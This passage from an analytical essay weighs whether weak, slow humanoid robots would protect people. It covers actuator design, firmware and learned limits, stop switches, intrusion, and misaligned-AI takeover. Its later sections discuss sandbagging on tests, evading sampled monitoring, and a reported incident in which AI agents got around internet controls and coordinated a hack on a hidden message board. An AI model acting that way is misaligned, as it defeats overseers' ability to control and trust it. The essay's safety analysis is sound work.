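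Low gearing helps less in practice than the example suggests. A 10:1 joint needs a motor with ten times the torque to match a 100:1 joint, and *Reacting to Contact* (2022) points out that a bigger motor has more rotor inertia. *AthenaZero* (Morgan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) cites idealised scaling laws under which this extra inertia cancels the benefit of low gearing if the motors weigh the same. But real gears add their own inertia and friction, so low gearing usually still helps.

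Morgan and colleagues tested this by swinging a 1 kg pendulum into the wrists of two robot arms. Their own arm, with a gear ratio of only 5:1 at the shoulder, had an effective mass of 0.83 kg, and the force peaked at 124 newtons. A Franka arm, which has much higher gearing, had an effective mass of 3.3 kg and a peak force of 208 newtons. But their arm can also move fast enough to throw a tennis ball at 30.8 m/s, about the speed of a car on a motorway, and its low effective mass would not do much to protect a person whose head was hit by the hand during such a throw.

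High gearing also makes a joint hard to push backwards, because the gears multiply the motor's friction. *Tello Leg* (2022) notes that this resistance grows faster than torque as the gear ratio rises. If a highly geared arm lost power while pinning someone, it might stay clamped in place. Each of Blue's belt drives takes about 0.9 newton-metres to turn backwards, or a push of 3 newtons at 0.3 m from the joint, so almost anyone could push the unpowered arm away.

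### Springs, tendons and clutches

One remedy for a heavy rotor is to put a spring between the gearbox and the limb. *The path towards contact-based physical human-robot interaction* (2024) describes this arrangement, called a series elastic actuator, as a way to absorb the energy of a collision. The limb still strikes with its own mass, but the spring gives, so the rotor's energy reaches the person more gradually.

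Suppose the rotor geared at 100:1, with an effective mass of 11 kg, presses on a trapped chest at 0.63 m/s. Without a spring, the rotor alone would produce a peak force of about 330 newtons. A spring with a stiffness of 300 newton-metres per radian would reduce this to about 110 newtons, provided the motor stopped driving at contact.

A spring in a robot's joint limits how abruptly the robot can hit, but not how hard it can eventually push, because the force keeps rising as long as the motor keeps winding up the spring. The 2009 paper *Modeling and Application of Series Elastic Actuators* proposed that people could work near a powerful robot with such joints if the joints had maximum force limits. In that scheme, the force limits come from the control system rather than from hardware like the springs.

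Springs also make the arm less precise. Mehta and Losey (2025), in *Combining Performance and Passivity in Linear Control of Series Elastic Actuators*, say that springs make the arm oscillate, and propose adding a damper and controlling the motor's side of the spring more tightly. A designer under pressure to improve accuracy might instead fit a stiffer spring in the next version.

1X took another route with its earlier robot Eve. In the Ansys interview, Børnich said that Eve used synthetic fibre threads, shared between actuators, with light motors that turn slowly and produce high torque. Such motors need little gearing, so their rotors add little effective mass. Tendons can also let a designer put heavy motors in the body instead of the arm. This kind of drive softens collisions, but the robot can still pin someone. If a tendon snaps, the joint probably goes limp, which is safer than seizing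 unless the robot is holding something heavy.

A slipping clutch does cap force. A spring presses its plates together, and they slide once the torque passes a set value. A clutch that slips at 40 newton-metres would limit the force at a hand 0.5 m from the joint to 80 newtons, whatever the software commanded, but it would allow 200 newtons at 0.2 m. Worn plates slip too early, so the robot might drop a load, while corroded plates might stick and remove the protection without anyone noticing. Changing the setting usually takes a spanner. In a humanoid's leg, a clutch would slip when the robot needed the most torque to catch itself.

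### Heat, fuses and current limits

A motor's torque is roughly proportional to its current, but the heat in its windings rises with the square of the current. Tripling the torque therefore means roughly nine times the heat. The motor can withstand this briefly because its metal takes a while to warm up.

Blue's designers relied on this. Gealy and colleagues estimate that Blue's shoulder can produce about 20 newton-metres continuously and at least 35 for 23% of the time. It could hold 2 kg at arm's length, with torque to spare, for about two minutes, which is longer than most struggles would last. It would then have to rest for seven minutes.

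The gap is larger in newer designs.

| Joint or arm | Peak | Sustained | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper-arm joint (Kim and colleagues) | 180 N·m for 26 s | 56 N·m for 30 min | 3.2 |
| Forearm joint (Kim and colleagues) | 12.6 N·m for 15 s | 3.9 N·m for 45 min | 3.3 |
| Whole arm (Kim and colleagues) | 20 kg | 5 kg | 4 |
| Blue's shoulder | at least 35 N·m | 20 N·m | at least 1.75 |

*Learning Agile Perceptive Traversal of Sparse 3D Structures for Humanoids* (2026) reports an even wider gap for a humanoid that swings from bars. In its model of motor heating, which draws on real failures, the weaker joints eventually overheat under any steady load above a fifth of their stall torque, the most torque a motor can exert while held still.

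*Human-Level Actuation for Humanoids* (Sunbeam, 2025) argues that peak figures are a poor guide to how useful a robot is and that makers should publish what each joint can deliver once it is warm. That is sensible for a buyer, but someone judging the danger needs to know the most each joint can do when cold and for how many seconds.

Heat alone is therefore a poor safety limit, because it builds up too slowly. A fuse has the same weakness, since it melts only when too much current flows for too long. It stops a motor from pushing at full strength for minutes but lets short overloads through. A blown fuse also cuts power to the joint, which in a leg could cause a fall, and anyone can replace the fuse with a higher-rated one.

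Limiting a motor's current limits its torque immediately. AthenaZero's motors can take 130 amperes at their peak, but the off-the-shelf motor drivers that Morgan and colleagues bought supply only 70. They accepted this to save development time and regard the lost torque as a drawback, but a safety engineer could choose such drivers deliberately. Better drivers would nearly double the current. Even with the same drivers, anyone able to change their memory could raise the limit if it is stored there rather than set by the size of the components.

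### Why a useful robot has strength to spare

Choosing motors and drivers that can't exceed a safe force even for a moment would make the limits permanent, but a humanoid built this way would have trouble staying upright.

A 57 kg robot standing on one leg, with its knee 15 centimetres in front of the line of its weight, needs about 84 newton-metres of torque at the knee to hold that position. If it stumbles and lands on that leg with twice its weight, the knee needs about 168. With a lower leg 40 centimetres long, a knee that strong can push the foot forward with 420 newtons, three times the pain limit for a trapped chest. A strength limit built into the motor applies to both kicks and stumbles, so a robot made too weak to kick hard is also too weak to recover its balance and falls on people more often.

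Lifting raises the same problem. The Tesla Bot needs about 200 newtons of force to carry 20 kg and about 670 to deadlift 68 kg. Any physical limit that lets a robot lift a box with that much force also lets it press on a person just as hard.

A designer can at least put strength only where the robot needs it. Unitree lists up to 120 newton-metres of torque for the G1's knee but an arm load of only about 2 or 3 kg, depending on the version. An arm that weak is a physical safeguard, but it also limits the robot to carrying light objects. A robot on wheels doesn't need strong legs.

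Any humanoid that both walks and lifts will therefore have more strength than it should normally use near people. Something other than the motor, usually electronics and software, has to control when the robot can use that extra strength.

### Safety controllers, firmware and learned behaviour

The most trustworthy electronic limit is a separate safety controller, a small computer that reads the joints' positions and speeds, compares them with fixed thresholds, and cuts the power or triggers a stop if the robot exceeds one. Its program doesn't depend on the robot's task, so it can be short enough for engineers to check thoroughly. Sprout's independent processors work somewhat like this.

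Morgan and colleagues note that arms sold as "collaborative robots" are safe because of "programmed safeguards" rather than low inertia. So many of the robots that already work beside people are strong machines with an electronic limit. This counts in favour of such limits, at least against accidents in factories.

A safety controller can fail if a sensor gives a false reading or the installer enters the wrong threshold. It also can't recognise a slow movement that is dangerous for another reason, such as when the robot is holding a knife. Friedrich (2026), in *AI can't outrun a humanoid's hardware*, argues that makers should build fault detection and safe stopping into each joint from the start, as carmakers do with electronic steering and brakes. Friedrich works for the chipmaker Allegro MicroSystems, so he has an interest in the advice, but it seems sound. The limit counts as locked only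 if nobody can rewrite the thresholds over a network and the controller can cut the power without relying on the main computer.

Firmware, the software stored in a robot's motor drivers and other electronics, is easier to change than hardware. Makers use it to cap speed, torque and temperature because they can adjust the limits without new parts and correct mistakes with an update, though an update can also introduce mistakes.

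Inami, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Track Racing with a Commercially Available Humanoid*, show that such numbers are a poor guide to what a robot can do. They entered a Unitree G1 with its original motors in the Beijing games. Unitree's *G1 Brochure* (2025) lists a moving speed of 2 m/s, though Unitree elsewhere says "greater than" 2 m/s, so the figure was not a promised maximum. The team trained a new running program, starting from Unitree's published code, and the robot ran 100 metres in 24.3 seconds, an average of 4.1 m/s. In the 1,500 metres it kept up 3.2 m/s for nearly eight minutes, well above the Tesla Bot's 2.24 m/s.

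The caps on the robot's speed were settings in the team's own software, which raised the cap from 4 to 5 m/s for the last straight of the 400 metres. The actual limit was heat. In early trials, Unitree's firmware shut the motors down at about 130 °C, after about 50 metres, and the robot fell. The cutoff protects the motors but did not keep the robot slow, and the robot could have fallen on a person running beside it.

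The weakest limit is one that a robot has learned in training. Developers subtract points when the simulated robot does something undesirable, and the network adjusts to avoid the penalty. Inami and colleagues penalised high torque at the hip, and the bar-swinging humanoid learned to spare its joints because it was penalised for overheating. A penalty makes strong movements rarer in the situations the robot practised but doesn't forbid them, so the robot might still make one in an unfamiliar situation. Whoever supplies the next version of the network can also change the behaviour by accident on many robots at once. According to Boston Dynamics, once one Atlas has learned a task, its whole fleet can have it immediately.

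### Musk's stop chip

In a TED interview in 2022, Musk suggested that each robot should carry its own read-only memory chip, which nobody could change with a remote update, according to Teslarati's *Elon Musk on Optimus humanoid robot production and price*. The robot would stop if anyone said "stop stop stop". Quartz reported that Musk was already implementing the chip, but he only suggests it in the words Teslarati quotes.

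In 2023 he described more conventional switches. The owner could turn Optimus off with a remote control, a phone or a button, and Tesla could not override this, according to Tesla Oracle's *Tesla shares Optimus robot's AI progress*. A Tesla video showed a red button on the back of the prototype's neck. Someone being attacked would have to reach around the robot to press it. The phone and the remote avoid that problem, but they depend on a radio link and on the software that receives the signal.

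It is unclear whether any robot on sale has a chip like the one Musk described. Tesla Oracle's account of the prototype mentions the button but no chip, and a maker could fit one without advertising it. Until a maker documents such a chip and lets outsiders test it, buyers shouldn't assume their robot has one.

If the chip only passed the shouted command to the main computer, faulty or hostile software could ignore it, so the chip needs its own microphone and its own connection to the motors' power supply. But cutting the power to a walking humanoid may drop it on the person who shouted. Having the robot sit down first takes balance software, which is the complicated, frequently updated code that the chip is supposed to bypass. A reasonable compromise would be for the chip to request a controlled stop and cut the power a few seconds later, whether or not the robot had stopped.

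Making a chip impossible to update also makes its bugs permanent. If it turned out not to recognise children's voices, or a common accent, Tesla would have to replace the chip in every robot. Tesla could instead allow updates only through a cable behind a locked panel, so that nobody could alter the chip remotely but a technician could still repair it. The chip would need fewer repairs if its job were simple, and comparing a joint's speed with a fixed number is much simpler than recognising speech in a noisy kitchen.

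Letting anyone stop the robot is useful in an emergency, but it invites misuse. A burglar could stop a security robot, and a bored teenager could stop one that was helping his grandmother out of the bath. Sound from a television could also trigger the command by accident. If the chip falsely detected the command once in every thousand hours, a million robots listening for sixteen hours a day would make 16,000 needless stops daily. Most would only be annoying, but some would happen while the robot was supporting a person or carrying boiling water. Restricting the command to the owner's voice would prevent much of this, but a visitor pinned by the robot would be unable to use it.

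### What an intruder could change

Researchers reported in 2025 that attackers could remotely exploit flaws in Unitree's robots. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025), an assessment of Unitree's G1, found some sophisticated protections alongside "critical vulnerabilities", and concluded that a humanoid could leak data or be used to launch further attacks. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety and fewer with cybersecurity.

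An intruder who can replace a robot's software can remove any limit that exists only in that software. Storing the limit in electronics closer to the motors does not necessarily protect it. In Blue, a research arm, firmware updates reach the motor drivers over the same cable as the torque commands, so a compromised main computer may be able to change a limit stored in the drivers.

| Limit | What it caps | Would it survive a remote intrusion? | What an owner would need to do to raise it |
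|---|---|---|---|
| Motor, gears, battery voltage | power, top speed, effective mass | yes | change the parts |
| Spring or tendon drive | abruptness of a collision | yes | change the parts |
| Slipping clutch | torque | yes | tighten or replace it |
| Fuse | long overloads | yes | fit a bigger fuse |
| Undersized motor driver | peak current, and so torque | yes | replace the driver |
| Separate safety controller | whatever its program checks | only if locked and able to cut power itself | reprogram or bypass it |
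| Firmware | speed, torque, temperature | no | load new firmware |
| Learned behaviour | nothing for certain | no | load a new network |

Heat falls between the hard and soft limits. If an intruder disabled the temperature cutoff, the motors would still overheat and eventually burn out. But the intruder may need them for only half a minute, not the years their owner wants from them, so the cutoff loses most of its protective value when someone means to do harm.

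If someone hijacks a robot, only its parts and locked circuits limit its speed and strength, and buyers can't infer these limits from its normal behavior. They would need to know the highest speed and force the robot can reach with all its software limits removed. Makers could measure these with the robot bolted down on a test stand and publish the results.

### What an owner could change

Physical limits can stop a remote intruder, but an owner with tools can alter the hardware. Inami and colleagues fitted the G1 with metal plates to carry heat away from its leg motors, replaced its camera and added a third computer to the two built in, which together added only 1.5 kg. The plates helped the motors run hard for longer, though none of the changes made them more powerful. A fan roughly triples the rate at which Blue's arm sheds heat. Because the heat a motor produces is proportional to the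 square of its torque, the same motors can then sustain about three-quarters more torque.

A new battery with a higher voltage could raise a robot's top speed, much as people tamper with electric scooters, if the electronics could withstand it. Owners also have ordinary reasons to open their robots, such as repairs. Boston Dynamics sells Atlas with modules that customers can replace in the field, and offers customers a certification in self-repair. A robot that is easy to repair is usually easier to alter. A maker could program each robot to reject unfamiliar parts, but that check would itself be software, and it would make legitimate repairs more expensive.

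Few owners would replace a robot's parts to get around its limits, and most who did would want a faster or more capable robot rather than a weapon. Replacing parts also changes only one robot, while a bad software update can reach thousands overnight. This is a good reason to prefer physical limits, even though a determined owner can defeat them.

But a hard limit applies only to the robots that already have it. In August 2026, Unitree released a video of a new humanoid, developed in little more than three months, that it said could run at 12.66 m/s, according to Yicai's *Unitree's 'Superman' Robot Smashes Human Record for Standing Vertical Jump* (2026).

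## What the limits do against an AI system set on harm

If a maker built every limit into the motors and nobody ever changed the parts, the robots would stay slow and weak even if a misaligned AI took control of them. Whether that would protect people depends on the argument's fifth premise, that an AI system set on harm would have to act through such bodies.

### Limiting what a system can do

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described two ways to control AI far more capable than people in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Developers can try to choose the system's goals, which he called motivation selection, or limit what it can do, which he called capability control. Building weak robots is a form of capability control, because a small motor produces little torque whatever the goals of the system driving it.

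*Superintelligence 13*, a reading group's notes on the book, lists several kinds of capability control. Boxing minimizes an AI system's contact with the outside world, and stunting limits its abilities or information. Developers can also reward the system for cooperating, or set tripwires that shut it down when it crosses some boundary.

Making robots weak is closest to boxing, which means restricting an AI system's access to the outside world. Bostrom's examples of capability control included denying a system robotic arms and internet access, according to Hot Air's *How to create super-intelligent machines that won't kill us* (2015). Musk's proposal gives the system arms but makes them weak.

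A weak body limits only the robot's own movements, whereas confining the software restricts everything that leaves the computer, including messages, payments and commands to other machines. A home robot that its owner can pilot from another country, for example, must have an internet connection, and weak motors don't restrict what the AI system sends over it.

Limiting a robot's strength has one advantage over confining an AI system in a box, which is that a weak robot can still do useful work such as folding laundry. A tight box makes a system nearly useless because the system has to interact with the world to be useful. Bostrom also expected any box to fail before long, partly because a superintelligent system might trick the people guarding it. Persuasion can't raise a motor's maximum torque, although a system might persuade someone to install a stronger motor.

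### The case for weak bodies

Developers have no reliable way to find out what an advanced AI system is trying to do, and a system might hide its abilities by deliberately doing badly in tests. *Option control*, an essay on restricting what AI systems can do, lists this among the main difficulties. A test of a motor's strength avoids the problem if the tester drives the motor directly. If the tester instead asks the robot to push as hard as it can, the system could hold back.

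Slow robots also give people more time to notice that something is wrong. *Option control* describes how a person or program checking an AI system's actions can recognise a harmful one too late to stop it. A robot moving at 10 m/s crosses a 50-metre warehouse in 5 seconds. At Musk's 5 mph it takes 22 seconds, and at the factory speed of 250 mm/s it takes more than three minutes, which is long enough for a guard to walk over and look.

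Overseers can also miss harmful actions because they check too few. In the essay's example, they examine one action in a thousand, so a system that needs only five bad actions to escape has a 99.5% chance that nobody examines any of them (0.999⁵). A robot that can carry only 2 kg at a time has to make many trips. If that limit turned a five-step plan into a thousand-step one, the chance would fall to about 37%.

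Weak robots would also make it easier for people to switch an AI system off by hand. The reading group's notes quote the science writer Brian Clegg, who thought Bostrom had paid too little attention to ways of cutting the power, if necessary by shutting down the power station. Robots that technicians can push aside would struggle to keep them out of a power station. This helps only if people know which computers the system runs on and can do without whatever else depends on those computers.

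Perhaps the best argument for the limits is that AI systems depend on people. Workers keep the computers running by repairing power lines and replacing failed servers, and few robots have the dexterity to do this work. A system that got rid of people would therefore soon lose its electricity. A reader of the newsletter Understanding AI suggested preserving this dependence by banning robots that can do physical work only people can do now.

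That comment is about the closest thing to a direct argument for Musk's proposal in the public debate on AI risk. Another reader, commenting on the *Superintelligence 13* notes, included slower movements in a long list of ways to restrain an AI system, as a last resort. Hardly anyone else seems to have argued for or against slow, weak robots as a defence against misaligned AI, so most of the arguments have to come from work on related questions.

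### How much time the limits would buy

If each robot can do less, anyone who wants to replace human workers or soldiers needs more robots. How long that delays the replacement depends on how fast factories can build the extra robots.

Davidson and Hadshar (2025), of the research group Forethought, wrote *The Industrial Explosion*, which they call a rough research note, about what would happen if robots could build more robots. In a forum version of the note, they report that the number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double. They tentatively estimate that with today's physical technology and abundant AI labour, it could double in about a year.

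Production of humanoid robots is growing faster, from a much smaller base. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* estimates that makers produced roughly 16,000 in 2025 and that output was doubling every six months. Epoch AI warns that this rate comes from a "tiny, anomalous base", so it may not last.

If the limits mean that it takes four robots to do the work of one strong robot, the number of robots has to double twice to make up the difference.

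| Time for the number of robots to double | Delay from needing four times as many |
|---|---|
| 6 years (the last doubling of all robots) | 12 years |
| 1 year (tentative estimate with abundant AI labour) | 2 years |
| 6 months (output of humanoids in 2025) | 1 year |

A delay of 12 years would give governments and researchers time to work on better safeguards, but a year or two would not help them much. The delay is shortest when AI is doing much of the work, which is also when a misaligned system would be most dangerous.

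Another weakness in the argument from dependence is that replacing a failed server takes more skill than strength. Many servers weigh less than the 20 kg the Tesla Bot was meant to carry. Today's robots can't do such work reliably, but much of what they lack is software. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* argues that an AI system able to do every remote job could also operate a robot. If so, weak robots might become skilled enough to keep the computers running without human help, and a limit on their strength would not prevent it.

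### Harm without a body

In July 2026, AI models breached another company's security without using any robots. OpenAI was testing several models' hacking skills, with some of their safeguards reduced, when the models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

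OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate at its offices for a total of six days. They found that the AI agents had used an unauthorised message board to coordinate a hack lasting several days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two of the researchers worked for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the third came from Redwood Research under a contract with METR.

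The attack shows that AI agents can cause harm together, against their developer's wishes, without controlling a robot. It caused no reported injuries, and it is not an example of an AI system setting out to hurt people. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had found no malicious intent and said the models were only trying to solve the test they had been given.

An AI system that set out to do harm would have options besides using robots. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) compare such a system to a rogue state. North Korea has stolen billions through hacking and cryptocurrency theft, and they suggest that an AI system could do the same to pay for larger plans, or blackmail people who opposed it. A system with money could also hire people strong enough for the job. In Davidson and Hadshar's account, the first stage of rapid industrial growth relies on human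 labour directed by AI, before fully autonomous robot factories take over.

An AI system can act through software, organisations and the people who use it, as well as through a robot body. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes this point in reply to the objection that AI has no body. It adds that experiments in which language models use software tools don't show that the models could reliably run critical infrastructure.

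It is much less clear whether such a system could disempower or kill everyone. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that researchers had described the path from losing control of an AI system to catastrophe only "in broad strokes". It noted that computer viruses have spread almost irreversibly for decades without collapsing the internet. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) also observed that discussions of a sudden loss of control tend to focus less on concrete scenarios.

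The computer scientist Ernest Davis doubted that a large gain in intelligence would bring an equally large gain in power, according to *Superintelligence 8*, from the same reading group. If he is right, a brilliant system with only an internet connection might cause a great deal of damage but still need physical force, or at least physical labour, to take over. Limits on robots would then matter more. They would matter little to someone who expects a system to win by hacking and persuasion alone.

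The premise is therefore false for serious harm in general, because an AI system can steal, sabotage and deceive without a robot. It might be partly true for a complete takeover, since nobody has shown that a system could keep power without controlling the physical world.

### What weak robots could still do

Even when an AI system needs robots to cause harm, it may not need strong ones. Hendrycks and colleagues sketch a scenario in which a system hacks humanoid robots, such as Tesla's, and uses them to spread biological weapons. These robots need to move around and handle objects, but they don't need to overpower anyone. Hendrycks and colleagues add that other plans might be faster and rely less on robots.

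Besides driving a car, a weak robot could operate many forklifts and excavators, whose controls need little force because people use them all day. It could also multiply its force with simple tools. With a chain hoist that has a mechanical advantage of 20, a pull of 50 newtons lifts about 100 kg, ignoring friction, though the robot has to pull 20 metres of chain for each metre of lift.

For the same reason, weak robots could help build strong ones. People can't lift a 2,350 kg industrial robot either, so they assemble such machines with cranes and powered tools. A rule that every humanoid must be weak would not stop humanoids from working in a factory that makes strong robots, so somebody would also have to control what the factory makes.

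Many of the machines an AI system could use are not humanoids. Epoch AI estimates that makers produced about 16 million drones in 2025, roughly a thousand for every humanoid, along with 81,000 four-legged robots and 570,000 robot arms. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* models a takeover scenario that involves drones and biological weapons. Limits on humanoids would not slow drones, which few people could outrun.

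A robot can also do harm just by being in the house. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, warn that someone with access to robots' cameras and microphones could track people's movements around the clock and use what they learned as leverage over them. Unlike a fixed security camera, a robot can move from room to room. Perlo, Robey and colleagues also worry that people might believe false or slanted information from a robot they trust. Both harms could be easier for a robot to do if nobody fears it.

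Perlo and colleagues take physical attacks seriously, citing research showing that attackers can use language to bypass commercial robots' safety rules, much as they can with chatbots, and make the robots run into people. Limits on speed and force would reduce the injuries from such a collision, which is probably their clearest benefit against a deliberate attack.

### How numbers make up for weakness

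A single struggle is a poor guide to what would happen if many robots acted together. Two simple laws of combat, which the English engineer Frederick Lanchester published in 1916, help show how far greater numbers can make up for individual weakness.

Suppose R robots fight H people. Let r and h be the fighting effectiveness of each robot and each person, meaning how quickly each one puts opponents out of action. Suppose also that a robot is a quarter as effective as a person, so r = h / 4.

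If the fighters can meet only one at a time, as in a narrow corridor, the extra robots have to wait their turn. Each side's strength is then its numbers multiplied by its effectiveness, and the sides are equal when

r × R = h × H

Under Lanchester's linear law, if each robot is a quarter as effective in a fight as a person (r = h / 4), the two sides are evenly matched when there are four robots for every person (R = 4H). Ten people could therefore hold off up to 40 robots.

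If everyone can attack at once, each side loses fighters at a rate that depends on how many opponents it still faces:

dH/dt = −r × R

dR/dt = −h × H

From these two equations it follows that r × R² − h × H² stays the same throughout the fight. The sides are equal when it is zero, or

r × R² = h × H²

With r = h / 4, this gives R = 2H, so 20 robots would be a match for ten people. Under this square law, a side's strength grows with the square of its numbers, because a larger side does more damage and has more fighters to absorb the damage it receives. If 30 robots fought the same ten people, about 22 (√(30² − 4 × 10²)) would still be working when the last person was out of action.

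The table shows how many robots it takes to match one person as the robots get weaker.

| Effectiveness of each robot | Robots per person, linear law | Robots per person, square law |
|---|---|---|
| half a person's | 2 | 1.4 |
| a quarter | 4 | 2 |
| a sixteenth | 16 | 4 |

Under the square law, designers have to make each robot a quarter as effective to cancel out a doubling in the number of robots. Factories may be able to double their output much more easily than designers can keep weakening each robot, especially if the robots still have to do housework.

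These numbers are only an illustration. Nobody has measured how effective a robot is in a fight with a person, so the figure of a quarter is an assumption, and halving a robot's strength would not necessarily halve its effectiveness. The laws also assume that all fighters on a side are identical and keep fighting to the end. In practice, people run away, shut doors and call for help, and robots fall over and run out of charge. Analysts have compared the laws with records of real battles, with mixed results.

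Weapons could greatly change the answer, because a gun takes little strength to use. A robot with weak arms and a gun might be far more than a quarter as effective as an unarmed person. Lanchester's square law suits fighters with guns, who can all fire at once. Without weapons, only a few robots can get close enough to grab the same person, so the true ratio probably lies between those given by Lanchester's linear and square laws.

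Both laws also count only the fighters who are present, so a low speed limit helps people by keeping robots in separate homes from gathering quickly, unless they have transport. At 5 mph, a robot takes about seven and a half minutes to travel a kilometre. But the robots might not need to gather. If one home robot attacked its owner, neighbours and the police could come to help. If 100,000 robots in a city did so in the same minute, most of their owners would have no one to help them.

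### Coups and the "robot army"

A person who commanded many robots could be dangerous even if the robots' AI followed orders exactly. Would-be dictators have always needed other people's help, and soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this obstacle by letting leaders replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them. Developers could also make those systems secretly loyal to someone else. Forethought thinks that a very small group, or even one person, could then seize power in an established democracy.

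A robot that any protester can push over would be a poor substitute for a soldier. If all robots were that weak, a coup would still need people, and some of them might refuse. But Forethought is largely concerned with military robots, which armies would want to be strong, fast and armed. Limits on household and factory robots would therefore help mainly against someone who tried to turn a large civilian fleet into a private force.

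Perlo and colleagues describe a slower route to the same outcome. As robots take over physical work, their owners rely less on workers, who lose much of their bargaining power. The owners could eventually gain enough control over the economy to make a coup possible. Robots can have this effect without being able to win a fight, because they only have to be good enough at the job, which every maker is trying to achieve.

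On a call with investors in October 2025, Musk asked whether he would have "at least a strong influence" over Tesla's "robot army" once the company had built it. He was arguing for a pay package that would raise his stake in Tesla from 13% to about 25% if the company met targets including the delivery of a million Optimus robots, according to The Autopian.

Musk said he did not want complete control. He wanted enough votes to sway Tesla's decisions, but not so many that he couldn't be fired "if I go insane", according to Bloomberg's *Musk Hijacks Tesla Earnings Call to Vouch for His Pay Plan* (2025). The remarks were about shareholder votes, and "army" may have been just a colourful word for a large number of robots.

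Even so, they show how the problem changes with scale. In 2021 Musk was talking about one person facing one robot, and making the robot weak was a sensible answer. On the assumptions above, a million robots, each a quarter as effective as a person, would match 250,000 unarmed people under the linear law or 500,000 under the square law. Weak motors don't affect who commands such a fleet. The off switch that Musk described in 2023, which Tesla could not override, would do more to keep control with the owners, if it worked and they could reach it.

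### False reassurance

People who believe that a weak robot is harmless may be less careful with it. A family might give it the door code and their bank password, and a manufacturer might spend less on cybersecurity. The way Musk presented the Tesla Bot encouraged people to think of the danger as a physical fight. Gawker's *Tesla to Build Robot Designed to Have Its Ass Kicked*, for example, accepted that the robot "may not be able to defeat humans in combat" and then discussed the jobs it might take.

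*Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of the risks and defences, finds little agreement on how much risk from robots is acceptable in homes and public places. Without an agreed standard, buyers have little else to judge by and may put too much trust in a simple promise such as "you can outrun it".

The limits could do more harm than good if they falsely reassure people. Suppose a tenth of the danger from misaligned AI requires strong robots, and the limits remove all of that tenth. If people then relax their other precautions and the remaining nine-tenths grows by more than about 11%, the total danger is higher than before (0.9 × 1.11 ≈ 1). The figure of a tenth is invented, but the smaller the true share, the less complacency it takes to cancel the benefit.

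This is an objection to relying on the limits alone, and a safeguard can be worth having even if it is not enough. Sienicki and Sienicki describe several barriers that could prevent a capable AI system from causing a catastrophe, including testing, restricted access and the ability to intervene. One effective barrier can stop a particular chain of events if it acts on the mechanism involved. Perlo and colleagues likewise want protection at several levels, from the AI model to the organisation that uses it.

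If three safeguards each fail one time in ten and their failures are unrelated, all three fail together only one time in a thousand. Failures of software safeguards are often related, because an intruder who gains control of a robot's main computer may be able to switch off several at once. The intruder can't switch off the limits of a small motor this way. A small motor may therefore add more protection than another equally reliable software check against harm that requires the robot's own strength. It adds no protection against theft, spying or persuasion, which don't depend on the motor.

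Researchers could test how reassurance affects people's behaviour by telling some owners that a robot is too weak to hurt them, telling others nothing, and comparing how much access each group gives it. Until someone does so, makers could reduce the risk by claiming only what the limits can deliver, such as milder injuries when the robot bumps into someone.

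## Whether makers and regulators will keep robots weak

The argument's sixth premise is that makers will keep building weak robots even when customers ask for stronger ones. Whether they do depends on how much less useful work a weak robot can do, and on whether any law stops rivals from selling stronger ones.

### Jobs that need strength

The table gives rough forces for some common jobs. For comparison, ISO's pain limit for sustained pressure on a trapped hand or chest is 140 newtons.

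| Task | Total force | Per hand, using both |
|---|---|---|
| Open an interior door that meets US accessibility rules | 22 N | 11 N |
| Hold a 3 kg saucepan | 30 N | 15 N |
| Carry a crate of twelve full glass bottles (17 kg) | 170 N | 85 N |
| Help a 70 kg person out of a chair, taking a third of their weight | 230 N | 115 N |
| Tighten a car's wheel nut to 120 N·m with a half-metre wrench | 240 N | 120 N |
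| Lift a 70 kg patient | 690 N | 345 N |

On these figures, a robot that could push with up to 140 newtons with each hand, in any position, could do everything here except lift the patient. But a motor limits torque, so the maximum force at the hand changes with the arm's position. If the shoulder motor is chosen to allow at most 140 newtons when the hand is 30 cm from the shoulder, its maximum torque is 42 newton-metres. With the arm stretched out to 60 cm, the same torque gives only 70 newtons. Holding up a 3.5 kg arm uses about 10 of the 42 newton-metres, which leaves about 53 newtons per hand. Using both hands, the robot could take 11 kg off a shelf at arm's length, but it could not lift the crate from there.

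A robot that lifts patients must be heavy as well as strong, because a light one would tip over while holding someone out in front of it. The Japanese research institute RIKEN built a 230 kg care robot for this job, RIBA-II, and its 2015 successor, Robear, still weighed 140 kg. If the robot's two arms shared the patient's weight equally, the arm under the thighs would also press with 345 newtons, which exceeds ISO's contact limit of 220. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, a report by a study group of the engineers' association IEEE, describes holding people, for example to help them out of bed, as "beyond the collaborative standard" (Prather and Keller, 2025).

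A weak robot could do some heavy tasks with the help of equipment. It could fit a patient's sling and let a ceiling hoist do the lifting, as nurses do, or turn a tight bolt with a wrench twice as long. Hospitals already have hoists, but most homes don't, and a family that has to install one may doubt that the robot is worth having.

### What slower motion does to output

*3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues, 2020) gives speed limits for two common factory arms moving towards a table where a worker's hand might be. Under the ISO formula, the limits are 0.13 and 0.16 m/s if the arm could clamp the hand, and twice that, 0.26 and 0.32 m/s, if it could not.

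An arm that travels 1.2 metres for each part it moves, and spends two seconds gripping and releasing it, handles 1,125 parts an hour at 1 m/s, ignoring the time it needs to speed up and slow down. At 0.26 m/s it handles about 540, and at 0.13 m/s about 320. If the arm has to slow to 0.13 m/s only for the last 10 cm above the table, because nobody can reach the rest of its path, it still handles about 930. A 0.13 m/s limit can therefore reduce output by between a sixth and nearly three-quarters, depending on how much of the movement it covers.

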